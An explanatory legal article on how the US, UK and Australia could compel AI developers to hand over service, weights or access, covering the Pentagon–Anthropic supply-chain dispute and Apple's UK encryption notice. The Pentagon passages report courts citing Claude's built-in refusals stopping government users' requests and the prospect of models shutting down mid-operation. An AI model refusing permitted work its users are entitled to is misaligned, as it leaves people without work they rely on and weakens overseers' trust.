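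Officials using the information power can also inspect a company's records and property, so they might try to extend it to model weights. The company could answer that the power exists to find out what industry can do, and that an agency running a copy of the model goes beyond that purpose. The maximum fine for refusing is only $10,000, but an individual who wilfully refuses can also go to prison for up to a year.

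### Is the Act still in force?

Most of the Act's powers end on a fixed date unless Congress renews them, which it has done at least 53 times. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gave the date as 30 September 2026. Congress then included a short extension in a stopgap funding bill, which became law on 2 September after votes of 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House (GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). The extension moves the end date to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). In October the government announced up to $150 million in funding under the Act for oil refineries (Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026).

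The Act is therefore still in force in early December, but it could lapse soon. Congress had not passed another stopgap by the end of November (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The Act previously lapsed in October and November 2025, until Congress revived it. According to guidance from the law firm Haynes Boone, the government generally can't issue new orders under the expired powers during a lapse, but a company must still perform contracts it made under the Act beforehand.

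### Four demands, from easiest to hardest

Suppose first that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to process its queries before everyone else's. That is an ordinary use of the priorities power. The military would get the same model as other customers, with the same conditions and refusals. It would not get the weights or anyone else's chats. Customers who had to wait could not sue Anthropic for damages, because the Act protects companies that comply with an order.

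The government could next demand the same model without the contractual limits on its use. The law is unclear because each side can describe the product differently. The government would say that it is requesting an existing product on new terms, since Claude, Anthropic's model, has the same weights and abilities whatever the contract forbids. It could rely on the allocation power, which lets the president set conditions. Anthropic would say that the limits are part of the service and that it does not sell Claude to anyone without them.

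The Commerce Department's regulations give Anthropic some help, because a supplier can normally reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". But Commerce can direct otherwise. The government could also argue that Anthropic's terms were negotiable, because the company had already relaxed some of them for national security agencies. Rozenshtein thinks neither side is certain to win, though the breadth of the allocation power favours the government.

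Even if the Pentagon won, it might not get what it wants, because a model trained to refuse certain tasks will refuse them whatever the contract allows. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), judges later noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The government would need the model retrained to remove those restrictions.

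Forced retraining looks much more like an order for a new product. Baker reports that some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, believe the Act lets them make a company accept contracts for things it doesn't ordinarily supply. He disagrees, writing that if Congress had intended this "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The default regulations support his reading, since they let a supplier reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed".

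Rozenshtein adds that courts are sceptical when officials claim vast powers based on ambiguous wording. This is the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court recently used to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs.

The government could argue that retraining Claude counts as a service under the Defense Production Act (DPA), which defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item. It would also start from a stronger position than the FBI did in the iPhone cases, because Congress wrote the DPA to compel companies, whereas the All Writs Act only fills gaps in other laws. A court might still refuse to make a company build something at odds with its own product. An order to retrain a model would also be hard to enforce, because a judge would find it harder to check whether researchers did their best to retrain a model they thought dangerous than whether a company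 had delivered a file.

If the government had the weights, it could retrain the model itself, and Anthropic would only have to hand over an existing file. The Act's definition of "materials" includes products and some technical information, so it might cover weights. But developers usually sell a model's answers and keep the model, so the weights could fall under the regulations' exception for items a company does not supply. They could also fall under the exception for items a company makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years.

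OpenAI might find those exceptions harder to use than a developer whose models have never left commercial data centres. Its o3 model runs on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, so the government could argue that OpenAI has already supplied weights to a customer. OpenAI could reply that it only supplied use of the model and never sold the weights.

Two further objections apply to any developer. First, a permanent transfer of a company's main asset resembles a requisition, and Congress let the Act's requisition power lapse in 1953. The government would answer that it was buying a copy and that the company still had the original. Second, before the president controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and that the military's needs would otherwise cause serious disruption. A model cannot run short the way computing capacity can, because it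 is a file that anyone can copy. The government might reply that one copy for the Pentagon does not control the civilian market, so the president need not make that finding.

If Hegseth had issued a formal order, Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest, because refusal is a crime, and to ask a judge immediately for a temporary restraining order. That would work reasonably well for a demand for service, which the company can stop providing if it wins, but it would be much riskier for model weights. Once an agency has copied the weights, the company can't be sure that a later court order will remove every copy, so it would need the judge to act before it handed them over.

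### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's military contract barred customers from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion. The Pentagon originally accepted these terms but came to oppose them. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts within 180 days, which would have removed both restrictions.

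On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms, threatening to invoke the DPA if he did not. Other developers had reportedly already accepted them, at least for unclassified work. Anthropic refused on 26 February, saying that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

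Hegseth did not issue a DPA order. On 3 March he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk", and Anthropic received the notice by email the next day. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Trump banned the company's products across the government. Hegseth also told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including non-military work.

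The Pentagon usually gives the supply-chain label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026). Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Hegseth used two laws to impose the label, so the company had to fight it in two courts.

### Two courts disagree

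Anthropic won the first case in August 2026, when Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

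It lost the second on 25 September. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted 2–1 to uphold the other designation, which Hegseth had made under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. They found "ample support" for the view that Claude was a risk to the department's information systems. They cited Claude's refusals and a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation then under way overseas. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail.

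The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that had succeeded in San Francisco. It thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because Anthropic supported more regulation of AI. It also thought the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. It left the president and the defense secretary to decide "how best to balance the competing risks". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

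The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Pentagon worried that Claude might refuse requests in the middle of an operation. That worry has an obvious connection to keeping Claude out of military systems, but not to telling contractors to end all dealings with Anthropic, since a contractor that uses Claude for its own payroll puts no operation at risk. Lin was reviewing the order to contractors, and it made a motive to punish easier to infer, as did the public attacks by Trump and Hegseth, who accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. But the two courts considered much the same events and reached opposite answers to the central question of why the government designated Anthropic.

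On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also says Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

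### Punishing a refusal is easier than overriding it

The designation did not give the Pentagon what it had asked for. Anthropic kept its weights and its two restrictions, and the military lost the use of Claude. A successful DPA order would have given the Pentagon what it asked for and kept Claude in military use. Rozenshtein pointed out before Hegseth had taken either step that the two measures rest on opposite claims, since a product can hardly be both so dangerous that the military must remove it and so essential that the military must compel access to it.

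Excluding a developer is still easier to defend in court than compelling one. The government needs authority from Congress to compel a developer. When it excludes one, it acts mostly as a customer, and the D.C. Circuit's majority was willing to defer to its judgement of the risk. The main limits on exclusion are the procedures in the supply-chain laws and the First Amendment's ban on punishing a company for its opinions. A developer that wants to avoid Anthropic's losses may comply with the government's demands without being ordered to. Anthropic warned in its petition that American companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

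The threat to use the DPA can work in the same way. Baker observes that officials sometimes get what they want by consulting a company that knows they have a power they could use. The threat did not work on Anthropic, which may have judged it weak because the law was untested. A company that earns more of its money from the government might decide differently.

### Other routes to weights and source code

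Besides the DPA, the government has several older powers that could apply to a model in unusual circumstances. It routinely uses most of them for other purposes, but there is no publicly known case of it using one to force an AI developer to hand over the weights of a leading model.

A federal grand jury subpoena is probably the simplest way to compel a developer to hand over a model. Prosecutors can use one to demand documents and files for a criminal investigation without showing probable cause. In *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a company objecting on grounds of relevance must show there is "no reasonable possibility" that the material will help the investigation. If prosecutors suspected a developer of lying to investors about how its model worked, they could plausibly demand source code and perhaps weights. A company can't refuse by claiming the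 right against self-incrimination, because only individuals have that right, and trade secrets can be subpoenaed.

The company could ask the judge to let investigators examine the material only on its premises, as companies often do with source code in civil lawsuits. Grand jury secrecy would also limit what prosecutors could do with a copy, although they may share foreign intelligence with other agencies. A subpoena lets investigators study a model as evidence, and an agency would be abusing that power if it sought the model for its own use.

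A search warrant requires probable cause, but agents carry it out themselves, so the company has no chance to object before the search. A warrant can cover the premises of someone who is not a suspect. Agents could seize weights in the rare case where the model is evidence, for instance if an employee had hidden a model stolen from a rival on the company's servers, or if someone had trained a model specifically to commit fraud.

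FISA also allows secret physical searches of property that a target owns or uses. As with individual surveillance orders, the target must be a foreign power or its agent, which an American developer is not. But if one of the developer's engineers were spying for another country, the FBI could seek an order to search his laptop or desk, and might find weights or code there.

The president can use emergency economic powers more easily to block a transfer than to compel one. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare an emergency over a threat from abroad and then block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. Foreign investment in an American developer might count as such an interest. But blocking property doesn't give the government ownership of it. The president can take ownership only during armed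 hostilities or after an attack, and only of property that belongs to the foreigners responsible. The Supreme Court rejected Trump's emergency tariffs, which relied on the same law, so a lower court would probably read the law narrowly if the government used it to claim model weights.

Invention secrecy orders work through the patent system. Under a 1951 law, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. In peacetime, an order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it repeatedly. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years. Violating one by disclosing the invention can lead to up to two years in prison. Inventors under an order can claim compensation for the loss it causes and for any use the government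 makes of the invention.

The government has applied these orders to software and cryptography before. In 1978 the National Security Agency obtained one against George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device, and officials withdrew it within months after academics protested. An AI company that applied for a patent on a new training method could receive one too. The agency would then have a written description of the method that competitors lacked. But developers do not patent weights, and they tend to keep their best training methods secret instead of patenting them, which leaves those methods largely outside this law.

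The president needs a law that allows the government to seize a model, even with payment. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, but it does not itself authorise the taking. During the Korean War President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do it. The DPA then contained a requisition power, which no longer exists, but Truman's lawyers had considered the procedure too cumbersome.

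One seizure power survives in the law on military conscription. The president can place compulsory orders for goods that the armed forces need and take over the factory of a company that refuses, in return for fair payment. The law covers articles that Congress has authorised exclusively for military use, so it fits a commercial chatbot poorly and would better fit a model built only for the armed forces.

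If the government lawfully took a copy of a model, the dispute would then be over how much it owed the developer. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can be property for which the government must pay. Officials might offer a share of what the model cost to train, since the developer would still have the original. The developer could claim far more if it showed that the government's copy made a leak likely and put its whole business at risk.

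### What Congress has considered

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would go further than any other bill towards giving the government access to model weights. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025 to set up a safety-testing programme in the Energy Department for the largest models. Officials could demand a model's code, training data and weights. A developer that released a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, which is large enough to matter to a developer, unlike the DPA's $10,000 penalty. Congress has not passed the bill, and for now developers give the government early access to new models voluntarily.

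Evaluators can learn more from a model's weights than from chatting with it, because with the weights they can remove its safeguards and test what a thief could make it do. But the government would then hold copies of the industry's most valuable files, which foreign spies would try to steal and other agencies might ask to use. The risk would depend largely on whether evaluators had to delete the weights after testing, or could run the tests on the developer's own machines.

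A second bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would make the DPA harder to use by letting the president invoke its priorities powers only to deal with a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but it had no Senate counterpart by mid-August. Under its rules, Hegseth would have needed to connect his demand to an emergency, which would have been made easier by the dozens of declared national emergencies in force at any time. The bill would also extend the DPA to September 2031, raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000, and stop officials from using the information power to collect sensitive personal details, which would protect chat records more than model weights.

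A third proposal relies on the government's position as a customer. An October 2026 bill would direct the defense secretary to write new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). A developer could avoid those requirements by not selling to the military.

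## What do UK technical capability notices demand, and what happened to Apple?

A UK technical capability notice orders a company to keep or build the means to help with British surveillance warrants, and forbids it to tell anyone. Parliament created a power specifically for this in 2016. That same year, when the FBI wanted Apple to write new software, it relied on a general US law from 1789. British ministers have since used their power on Apple, which withdrew its strongest protection for cloud data in Britain in February 2025. In November 2026 a tribunal confirmed, against the government's wishes, that Apple had received a notice. No court has yet decided whether the notice is lawful.

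### What a notice can require

The power is in section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*. The home secretary can give a notice to a postal operator, a telecommunications operator or anyone who plans to become one, so a start-up could receive one before it has a single customer. The notice can impose only the kinds of duty that ministers have listed in regulations. The Act lets that list include duties to do with:

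- providing particular facilities or services;
- equipment the company owns or runs;
- removing "electronic protection", such as encryption, that the company or someone acting for it has applied to communications or data;
- the security of the company's services;
- how the company handles or discloses information.

If a customer encrypts a file with his own software before uploading it, the company has applied no protection and has none to remove. End-to-end encryption is harder to classify. The company writes the software, but the key exists only on the customer's device, so the two sides could disagree about who applied the protection.

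Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that a notice does not authorise anyone to read anything, so a British agency would still need a warrant to read the chats of the man in Nairobi. The notice affects whether the warrant produces anything useful. Normally, a company that receives a warrant need not take steps that aren't reasonably practicable. But under the Act's text, as reproduced by the surveillance-law database GUARDINT, a company under a notice is judged as if it had already complied with that notice. So a company that ignored an order to keep its keys could not later answer a warrant by saying it had none.

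### From the minister to the company

Part 9 of the Act sets out the procedure. The home secretary must first consult the company and consider the notice's likely benefits, the number of users affected, the technical feasibility and the cost. The home secretary must then conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner, one of the senior judges who oversee surveillance powers, must approve it. The commissioner reviews the home secretary's reasoning as a court would when hearing a challenge to a government decision, and does not decide the question afresh. If the commissioner refuses, the home secretary can ask the head of the commissioners to decide instead.

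The company must obey the notice, and both it and its staff need the minister's permission to reveal that the notice exists. The government has to pay some of the company's costs. If the company disobeys, the home secretary can ask a civil court for an injunction.

A notice can go to a foreign company and require work abroad. The minister can serve it at the company's British office or anywhere in Britain where the company does business. British courts can enforce it against a company abroad if it concerns interception or records of who communicated with whom, but not if it concerns only help with hacking warrants.

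A company that objects can refer the notice back to the home secretary. A Technical Advisory Board then reviews the technical demands and the cost, while a Judicial Commissioner reviews whether the notice is proportionate. Both must let the company put its case. The home secretary can then withdraw the notice, but needs the chief commissioner's approval to change or confirm it. The company need not comply with the disputed parts during the review. Its last resort is the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance.

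### What Parliament added in 2024

Before 2024 a company could ask for a review and keep developing its product during the review. Now, until the review is over, it may not make any change that would reduce its ability to help with warrants.

Parliament also let the home secretary order a company to report certain planned changes a reasonable time before making them. The order can be given only to companies that have already helped with a warrant or other demand under the Act. It is also secret and does not need a judge's approval. The Home Office's *Policy statement on draft regulations for the notification of proposed changes* states that the purpose is to allow time to understand how a change would affect access.

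The technology trade body techUK objected in its *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill briefing*, which warned of intrusion on other countries' sovereignty and said Britain could become a less attractive place to offer technology services. The Home Office replied that the duty to report a change would not let the minister prevent it. That is true of the reporting duty alone, but the home secretary can combine the new powers. Suppose a chatbot company reports that it will soon encrypt saved chats with keys held only on users' phones. The home secretary could then serve a technical capability notice before the launch. If the company asked for a review of the notice, it would have to postpone the launch until the review ended.

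Some of the changes help companies. A notice now expires after two years unless the minister renews it or adds to it, and a judge must approve either step. But Parliament also widened the range of companies that can receive a notice. The Act now covers a company whose systems are entirely abroad if another company uses those systems to serve people in Britain. This could include an American cloud provider that hosts a chatbot.

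### National security notices

Under section 252, the home secretary can issue a notice ordering a telecommunications operator in Britain to take whatever steps the home secretary considers necessary for national security. These can include providing services that help an intelligence agency work "more securely or more effectively". A judge must approve the notice, and anything the operator does to comply with it counts as lawful. The home secretary may not use a notice mainly to get something that requires a warrant.

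This power looks more promising for obtaining model weights than a technical capability notice, which exists to support warrants. A minister could argue that running a copy of a British developer's model would make GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, more effective. The developer could reply, much as an American one could under the Defense Production Act, that handing over its weights is a requisition and not a "service" or "facility". There is no public record of a minister trying this.

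### Would an AI developer count?

Both kinds of notice depend on the term "telecommunications operator", which covers far more than phone companies. Under the Act, a communication can be data "of any description" and can pass "between a person and a thing", so a prompt counts as a communication even though only a computer receives it. American lawyers still have to argue that point under their own law.

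Under the Act, a telecommunications service gives people access to a system for transmitting communications and the means to use it, even if someone else runs the system. This includes helping people create, manage or store communications that may travel over the system. A chatbot that drafts an email and saves the conversation does all of these things. A company that offers such a service to people in Britain is an operator, so OpenAI and Anthropic probably qualify just as a developer based in London does.

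A developer could object that its servers compute answers rather than carry messages, and that the government's reading would make almost every website a telecommunications operator. The clause about creating and storing communications makes that argument difficult, though no court is publicly known to have ruled on it for a chatbot. A developer that only publishes weights for download has a better case, but it might still count as an operator because it controls an office network in Britain. A notice to such a developer would achieve little, since it would hold no users' chats.

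A notice to a chatbot company might require very little at first, because most developers can already read the chats they store. The notice would start to matter when the developer wanted to give up that ability. A notice can also support hacking warrants, so a minister might use one to try to make a British developer help send altered software to one suspect's device. An agency would then get much of the benefit of the developer's signing key without holding the key itself.

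### How Apple locked itself out

Apple encrypts what customers store in iCloud, its online storage service, but by default it keeps the keys in its own data centres, so it can unlock a customer's phone backup for the police. An optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, instead creates and stores the keys on the customer's own devices (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). With the setting on, Apple's servers hold only scrambled files, so Apple can produce only those in response to a warrant.

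Apple can no longer help a customer who turns on the setting and then loses access to the account, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). The customer has to use a device passcode, a recovery key or a contact chosen in advance. The setting covers backups, photos, notes and files, but Apple still holds the keys to email, contacts and calendars. Another fifteen categories of data are end-to-end encrypted whether or not the customer turns the setting on, according to KBY Technologies' *Tribunal Rules Apple Notice Cannot Stay Secret* (2026).

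### The dispute, January 2025 to July 2026

Britain gave Apple its first notice in January 2025, according to the Reuters report *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data* in The Jerusalem Post. The Washington Post revealed it on 7 February. The notice reportedly required Apple to be able to unlock protected iCloud data anywhere in the world. A data agreement with the United States bars Britain from targeting Americans, but Apple's ability to decrypt would have covered their accounts too.

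Later that month Apple announced that it was withdrawing Advanced Data Protection from Britain, as Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* recounts. New customers could no longer turn it on. Existing users kept it, but Apple said they would eventually have to turn it off themselves or lose the use of their iCloud accounts. Apple had set no deadline 21 months later. The civil liberties group Liberty (2026) cites an estimate that about 40 million people in Britain use iCloud, but the number who had turned on Advanced Data Protection isn't public.

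Martin thinks Apple effectively complied with the notice by withdrawing the feature. But a worldwide notice would have required more than a change in one country, and some British customers still have the feature. Withdrawal would come closer to satisfying a notice that covered only British users.

Apple challenged the notice at the tribunal. The government wanted the whole case kept secret, including Apple's name, and opposed even putting the hearing on the daily list. On 7 April 2025 the judges, Singh and Johnson, refused to hide what they called "the bare details of the case". Their ruling officially confirmed that Apple was suing over the power to issue notices, but not whether it had received one. Computer Weekly reported that the judges thought parts of later hearings might be public. The judges also said they had no power to grant a request from American legislators that Apple be free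 to discuss the matter with Congress.

Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals had brought a separate claim in March. The tribunal planned to hear it on assumed facts, with the government neither confirming nor denying that a notice existed. The tribunal also refused to let WhatsApp take part, according to Privacy International's *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders*.

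The American government put more pressure on British ministers than the litigation did. President Trump compared the demand to "something that you hear about with China". In July 2025 a British official told the Financial Times that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". On 19 August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had "agreed to drop its mandate" for access to Americans' encrypted data.

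Britain only partly backed down. On 1 October the Financial Times reported that it had issued a new order in September, this time covering only British users. Privacity International points out that "British users" could mean citizens, residents or anyone in the country. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim that month because circumstances had changed. Apple told Computer Weekly that it still could not offer Advanced Data Protection to British customers.

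Apple brought a second claim in July 2026, and Liberty announced it in August after the tribunal notified the other claimants. Neither side has explained the long gap between the second notice and the claim. Apple may have spent part of it on the formal review, which the home secretary has to finish before the disputed parts of a notice take effect. Reuters dates the second notice to July, which could be when the home secretary confirmed it after a review, or could be a mistake.

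### The ruling of 19 November 2026

By September 2026 the government still would not say whether it had given Apple a notice. Its policy is to "neither confirm nor deny" such reports, which only works if officials apply it every time. If they denied false reports and stayed silent about true ones, people could infer from their silence that a report was true.

At a hearing on 17 September, the government's lawyer said that abandoning the policy would "provide material assistance to hostile actors". Home Office witnesses said that ministers and officials had consistently followed it, and that investigations had not identified any government source for the newspaper reports. The tribunal took evidence first in public, then without the campaign groups, and finally without Apple as well. A lawyer appointed by the tribunal argued on behalf of the excluded parties.

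The three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), ruled for Apple and the campaigners on this point. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they found the newspaper briefings had taken place and that ministers, senior officials or political advisers had authorised them. The Home Office had given the judges no details of its leak investigations. The government had also let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general, while forbidding it to discuss the details with Congress. The judges noted that anyone could get the answer by asking Google's chatbot. In these circumstances, they called the gap between strong suspicion and official confirmation "a distinction without a difference".

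Courts normally accept a minister's assessment of national security risks unless it is irrational or legally flawed. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) explains that this deference depends on judges having confidence in how officials reached the assessment. The Home Office had weakened that confidence by producing no assessment of whether the April 2025 disclosures had done any harm. Judges had also become more demanding because of a 2025 case in which MI5, the domestic security service, turned out to have given a court false evidence.

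Keenan and Basri call this the first time a British court or tribunal has publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes. It may be of limited help to other companies, since the government lost largely because its own people had talked to newspapers and because American politicians had discussed the notice openly. A small AI company whose notice never reached the press could not make the same argument. In February 2026 the ICO, Britain's information regulator, had let the Home Office refuse to confirm the same notice under a freedom of information request because the request concerned security bodies.

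Some people with intelligence backgrounds doubt that keeping a notice's existence secret achieves much. Martin cites a 2018 essay by GCHQ technical officials, who expected the details of any access scheme to become public anyway and did not think criminals would simply switch services. Andrew Dwyer, a security researcher at Royal Holloway, University of London, argues that an order affecting millions of customers doesn't deserve the same protection as a live operation against one suspect.

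### What the 2027 hearing will decide

The content of the notice and two further judgments that the tribunal issued on the same day are still secret. The judges agreed that publishing all the technical material and evidence would harm national security. They will decide which details to release after the two sides exchange evidence. The full hearing was due in December 2026, but the parties now expect it in the first half of 2027.

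After the ruling, a government spokesperson said that Apple had helped police and intelligence agencies for years, and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". But Apple can't decrypt a backup protected by Advanced Data Protection, so to have that ability for every customer it would have to withdraw the feature or redesign it so that Apple could get the keys. Apple says it has never built a backdoor or master key and never will. Privacy International argues that any weakness built for one government gives hackers something to exploit and encourages other states to demand the same. The government answers that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home or car, and that the same should apply online.

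Apple challenges the notice on five grounds, two of which the tribunal can hear entirely in public. Those two are whether the power extends to interception outside the United Kingdom and whether ministers can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. Apple also questions whether the government consulted it properly and whether the notice interferes disproportionately with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights.

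The question about regulating security matters most to AI developers. If Apple wins on it, ministers could probably still make a developer help with chats it can read, but would find it much harder to stop the developer from offering a service whose chats it cannot read. If Apple loses, a developer could design such a service and then receive a secret order not to offer it in Britain.

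## What can Australia, Canada, France and China demand of their own companies?

Australia, like Britain, can order a company to build a means of access. Unlike British law, Australian law bars any order that would make a company build a "systemic weakness" into encryption or other security. Canada's parliament is close to passing a bill with a similar limit. French law requires companies to hand over encryption keys if they have them. Chinese law contains a general duty to help the intelligence services, though scholars dispute how much force that duty has.

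### Australia's requests and notices

Australia's parliament passed its assistance-and-access law in December 2018. The powers over companies are now in Part 15 of the *Telecommunications Act 1997*, which gives agencies three instruments:

- A technical assistance request asks for voluntary help. It can come from the head of ASIO (the domestic security service), the foreign intelligence service, the signals intelligence agency, or a police or anti-corruption body. The agency must tell the company that it may refuse.
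- A technical assistance notice compels a company to give help it is already able to give. The head of ASIO or of a police or anti-corruption body can issue one, though state agencies first need the federal police commissioner's approval.
- An Australian technical capability notice can make a company build an ability it lacks. The attorney-general issues it at the request of ASIO or one of the other agencies, and the communications minister must approve.

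No judge approves any of these. Agencies still need a warrant to read someone's messages, and a notice can only help them carry out that warrant. But the attorney-general issues ASIO's warrants, so the government could order a company to build something, and ASIO could then get a warrant to use it, without a serving judge having seen either the order or the warrant.

In Australia, a compulsory notice must serve national security or the investigation of a serious offence, which the law defines as one with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The official who issues it must consider it reasonable, proportionate, practicable and technically feasible. Before issuing a technical capability notice, the attorney-general must normally give the company 28 days to respond. The company can then ask for an assessment by a technical expert with a security clearance and a retired judge. The attorney-general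 must consider their report but does not have to follow its advice. The Law Council of Australia objects to this, among other things, in its *Review of the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access) Act*.

The Act lists the things a notice can require. They include:

- removing encryption or other protection that the company itself applied;
- providing technical information;
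- installing, testing or using software;
- changing a service, or substituting a different one;
- warning agencies of changes that would affect a warrant;
- concealing that an agency has done something covertly.

The last item does not cover false or misleading statements. An agency could therefore ask a chatbot company to keep quiet about recording a suspect's chats, but could not use this item to make the company tell the suspect that it records nothing.

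The attorney-general also can't order a company to develop the ability to remove its own encryption. If the company can already remove it, a notice may require it to do so. The attorney-general can't use these notices to add to companies' duties under Australia's separate laws on telephone interception and on keeping call records.

A company other than a telephone or internet carrier that disobeys a notice faces a fine of up to 47,619 penalty units, or about A$15.7 million at the 2025 rate of A$330 a unit. The company only has to comply as far as it is able, and it has a defence if the notice required it to do something abroad that would break the law there.

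Disclosing a notice is punishable by up to five years in prison. The ban covers employees and contractors as well as the company, and it applies even to a voluntary request that the company turned down. It has exceptions for legal advice, court proceedings and complaints to the official watchdogs. A company may also publish the exact number of requests and notices of each type that it received over a period of at least six months. American companies may publish less detail about national security letters.

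### Does the law cover AI developers?

The notices can go to any "designated communications provider", a term with 15 categories. One is a person who provides an "electronic service" with at least one user in Australia. An electronic service lets people reach material over a telecommunications network, and the Act counts websites as services and text as material. A chatbot clearly qualifies, so OpenAI and Anthropic are covered if they have at least one user in Australia.

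A cloud company that runs someone else's chatbot falls into another category, which covers services that help provide an electronic service. A firm that maintains the servers might also fall into this category.

It is harder to say whether the Act covers a company that trains a model and only publishes the weights. The Act applies to anyone who develops software likely to be used in an electronic service with Australian users, and a popular open model will end up in many such services. The developer could argue that weights are numbers and not software, but that argument would probably fail because the developer will usually also publish code to run them. A laboratory that trains a model purely for its own research, and lets nobody else use it, has the best chance of falling outside the law.

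As in Britain, a notice adds little to an agency's ability to get chats if the developer can already read them. The phrase "providing technical information" seems broad enough to cover source code, at least where an agency needs the code to carry out a warrant or find a flaw.

It is less clear that weights are covered. ASIO could argue that a copy of a model would help it to safeguard national security, and that the list includes assisting access to software. The company could reply that the list is about helping with investigations, which falls well short of handing over its main product. The payment rules support the company, because they let it recover its reasonable costs but make no profit, which suits a week of an engineer's time better than the purchase of a finished model. Australia's constitution also requires "just terms" when the federal government acquires property. There is no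 public record of an agency trying to obtain weights this way.

The power to change or substitute a service could matter more in practice. Suppose ASIO has a warrant against a man in Sydney who uses a chatbot on his phone. ASIO might require the developer to send only his phone a version of the app that copies his chats to the agency. Whether that is lawful depends on a limit in the Act.

### What counts as a systemic weakness?

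The Act cancels any part of a request or notice that would make a company build a systemic weakness into "electronic protection", which includes encryption and authentication (checking who a user is). It also cancels any part that would stop a company from fixing such a weakness. The ban explicitly covers building a new ability to decrypt, and anything that makes encryption or authentication less effective across a system.

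A systemic weakness is one that "affects a whole class of technology". The definition excludes a weakness that a company introduces selectively into technology connected with a particular person, even if the agency does not know who that person is. Under the law, this technology can be a service (as far as the person uses it), a particular device, or a particular software update on that device.

Even a weakness aimed at one person is unlawful if it is likely to endanger the security of anyone else's information. The test is whether it creates a "material risk" that an unauthorised third party could access otherwise secure information.

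Altering an app on the Sydney man's phone seems to be allowed, because the Act expressly mentions a particular update on a particular device. If ASIO instead demanded the developer's software-signing key, the notice should fail, because handing over the key would put every customer at risk. The file that the FBI wanted from Apple in 2016 is a harder case. It seems selective because it would have run on only one phone, but an Australian court would have to decide whether creating it posed a material risk to other customers.

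Australia probably could not have given Apple the order that Britain reportedly gave, because the order would have required Apple to build a new ability to decrypt. It is less clear whether Australia could stop a company from introducing a feature like Advanced Data Protection. The company might argue that holding customers' keys is a systemic weakness it is entitled to fix, and the government would argue that ordinary storage of keys is not a weakness.

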